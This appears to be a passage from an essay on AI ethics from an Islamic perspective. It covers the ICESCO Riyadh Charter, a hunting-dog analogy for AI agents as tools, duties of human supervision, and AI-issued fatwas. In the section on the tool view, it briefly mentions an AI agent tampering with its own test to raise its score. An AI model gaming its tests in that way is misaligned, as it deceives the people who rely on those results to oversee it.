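A Malaysian study, *Reconstructing Artificial Intelligence Ethics through Qur’anic Values of Ihsan and Amanah*, collects Quranic verses on amana and on ihsan, or excellence. It finds five themes in the verses on amana, including leadership, the prohibition of betrayal and honesty in transactions, and four in those on ihsan, ranging from social and legal conduct to God's reward. From these it draws the values of justice, responsibility and humanity, which are general enough to fit most secular codes of AI ethics. Ihsan is the more distinctive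 contribution, because it can give people reason to do more than the law requires. If the charity turned out to owe nothing, ihsan would still be a reason to find the five families, apologize and pay them.

AbuTaleb and colleagues derive rules for particular systems from the general aims of Islamic law. One aim is to protect the human intellect, so AI should support people's moral reasoning without replacing it. A developer might therefore make a system disclose its limitations or send personal religious questions to a qualified scholar. They also cite the maxim that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits. The charity could apply it by holding back payments until a person had reviewed every exclusion. A day's delay would usually be a minor drawback, though perhaps not after an earthquake, when a family might need the money that night.

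The Riyadh Charter has the most official backing. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), an intergovernmental body, announced it at a summit in September 2024. Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025) reports that 53 member states approved it unanimously.

ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) sets separate rules for AI systems, humans and institutions, which people "should not" confuse. Its principles of design concern human dignity, fairness, well-being and solidarity. Its principles of conduct ask developers and users to be wise, responsible, competent and reliable. Its principles of governance require human control, accountability for AI's effects, and ways to obtain redress and compensation. It also proposes a principle of "truth and authenticity", meant to go further than the usual demand that AI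 systems be transparent and explainable.

Expecting virtues of people and good design of machines fits the view that AI is a tool. But a right to compensation is of little use until someone decides who pays, and ICESCO's account does not specify how a developer and a charity would divide the cost. In December 2025, ICESCO (2025) announced an agreement with the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority to adopt and implement the charter. Hamdy, in *What Islam can contribute to the global AI ethics debate*, praises the charter as a framework that other countries could use. She also calls for experts and policymakers to create enforceable standards and certify ethical systems, which would give the charter more practical force.

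### Whether "tool" still fits

Unlike a hammer, a modern AI agent can work for hours on its own. Saparwadi and colleagues describe agents that study live market data, predict price changes, renegotiate contracts and decide how to carry them out without direct human intervention.

Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?* quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who says AI "is not a tool, like previous human inventions". Harari calls it an agent because it can make decisions independently of people. The essay agrees and argues that AI threatens to displace Adam's descendants, whom God chose as His vicegerents. So a Muslim can believe in human vicegerency and still reject the idea that AI is a tool.

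The disagreement over whether AI agents that act independently are tools is partly about what "tool" means. They are clearly not tools if a tool moves only as its user moves it. But if a tool is anything that cannot be blamed for what it does, their independence says very little about whether they are tools, since most people do not think a wolf is morally responsible for a kill even though it finds its own way to its prey.

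Islamic law already has rules for a helper that chooses its own route. Quran 5:4 allows Muslims to eat what trained hunting animals catch for them. Hadiths add that the hunter must send the dog and say God's name, as he would when slaughtering an animal himself. The dog decides where to run and makes the kill, but the law treats the kill as the hunter's. But if the dog eats some of the catch, the hunter should leave the rest, since the dog may have been hunting for itself. If a strange dog has joined in, he should leave the catch too, because he said God's name only over his own dog.

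On this model, an AI agent that follows its instructions can be its user's tool even when the user does not know each step it takes. The model fits less well when an agent tampers with its own test to raise its score, because the agent is no longer clearly doing what its user sent it to do. It is also harder to apply when several companies' agents work together and nobody can tell which one made a mistake. AbuTaleb and colleagues reject the comparison with dogs because they do not want it to excuse developers for accidents, but the hunting rules hold the hunter responsible for training the dog and for deciding when to send it.

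Defenders of the tool view can also reply that delegation increases a person's duty to supervise. Someone who hands over more work has to choose the system more carefully, give it clearer instructions and check more of what it produces. A trader who lets a program renegotiate contracts, for example, should limit the terms it may accept and review the deals it makes.

People can supervise an AI agent without repeating all its work. Suppose a charity serves 40,000 households and its agent wrongly excludes one in eight. An employee who investigated 20 of these households at random would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one that was wrongly excluded. That would show that something was wrong, although the charity would still need an appeals process to find most of the others. The method works less well for rare errors, and hardly at all if the employee cannot recognize a mistake.

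According to Quran 2:286, God does not burden anyone beyond their capacity. People who cannot supervise a complex AI system can usually still decide not to use it, and when they can, the verse does not excuse them from responsibility for it. If nobody can check an agent well enough for a particular job, the duty to supervise requires people not to give it that job.

The reply also works if a future machine has understanding and a will of its own. Calling it a tool would then be misleading, and it might share the blame for harm, but its owner would still answer for what she told it to do and how she supervised it. Deciding too early that a machine has reached this point is dangerous in practice, because liability usually falls on the direct causer and a company could try to pass its debts to a machine that has no money. This risk is a good reason for courts to be cautious, but it is not evidence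 about what the machine can understand.

### Handing over judgement

People can supervise a machine only while they can still judge its work. Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, warn that relying on AI for decisions may make people morally complacent, so that they abandon their ethical responsibilities to algorithms. Quran 4:58 gives this worry some support because it commands people both to return trusts and to judge justly, and a judge who signs whatever a program recommends without reading the case has not really judged it.

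The danger is clearest with fatwas. They are not legally binding, as UMK's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* notes, but people often follow them on serious matters. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of language models' knowledge of Islamic law, reports that Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama forbids chatbots to issue fatwas. It also reports that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to vet what AI produces on religious matters.

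AbuTaleb and colleagues oppose letting AI issue fatwas on its own, although they take the case for it seriously. They point to a shortage of scholars for the world's roughly 1.9 billion Muslims and say that without a chatbot, many people would have no guidance. However, tests of legal AI tools in early 2024 found hallucinations, or made-up content, in 17 to 34 percent of answers. Newer models rarely invent citations but can still apply a real precedent to the wrong situation, which is harder for a layperson to notice. AbuTaleb and colleagues also fear that people who get used to instant answers will stop consulting scholars.

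One argument against asking chatbots for fatwas is that false guidance damages religion, whereas waiting for a fatwa is usually only inconvenient. This is less convincing for urgent questions. A sick woman who has to decide before dawn whether to fast will act on some answer, and her own guess may be worse than a chatbot's.

Deferring to someone else's judgement cannot in itself betray the trust, because most Muslims already defer to scholars on difficult points of law. The important question is whether a competent person takes responsibility for the answer. The objection therefore counts strongly against a chatbot that issues rulings alone, and much less against one that helps a scholar find and compare texts. UMK's article and AbuTaleb and colleagues both allow the second use.

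AbuTaleb and colleagues also allow AI to transmit settled rulings, and governments already use it for religious guidance. In 2019 Dubai launched a "Virtual Ifta" service, which in its pilot phase was meant to answer about two hundred questions on prayer. The OECD describes NusukAI, an assistant in Saudi Arabia's official app for pilgrims, as offering religious guidance and other help in over 180 languages. If a pilgrim asks how many times to walk around the Kaaba, any competent teacher will say seven. If she adds that she fainted, lost count and has a flight that evening, she needs someone to apply the law to her case. A conversation can move from the first kind of question to the second in a single message, which makes a ban on AI fatwas hard to program.

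*JaleesBench* (2026) evaluates AI assistants as spiritual company. Under its rules, an assistant must not give a definitive ruling where scholars genuinely disagree, and should refer the person to a qualified scholar who can hear the full circumstances. It must also not treat a question as a transaction, because "It is a trust." On the tool view, the assistant cannot bear that trust, so the people who build and run it must bear it for the questioner.

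The scholar who receives the referral could become complacent too. Someone who lets AI draft every fatwa for ten years may lose the skill to notice a bad draft, and would then be supervising in name only. A fatwa council could reduce this risk by having its scholars answer some questions before seeing the AI's drafts and then compare the two.
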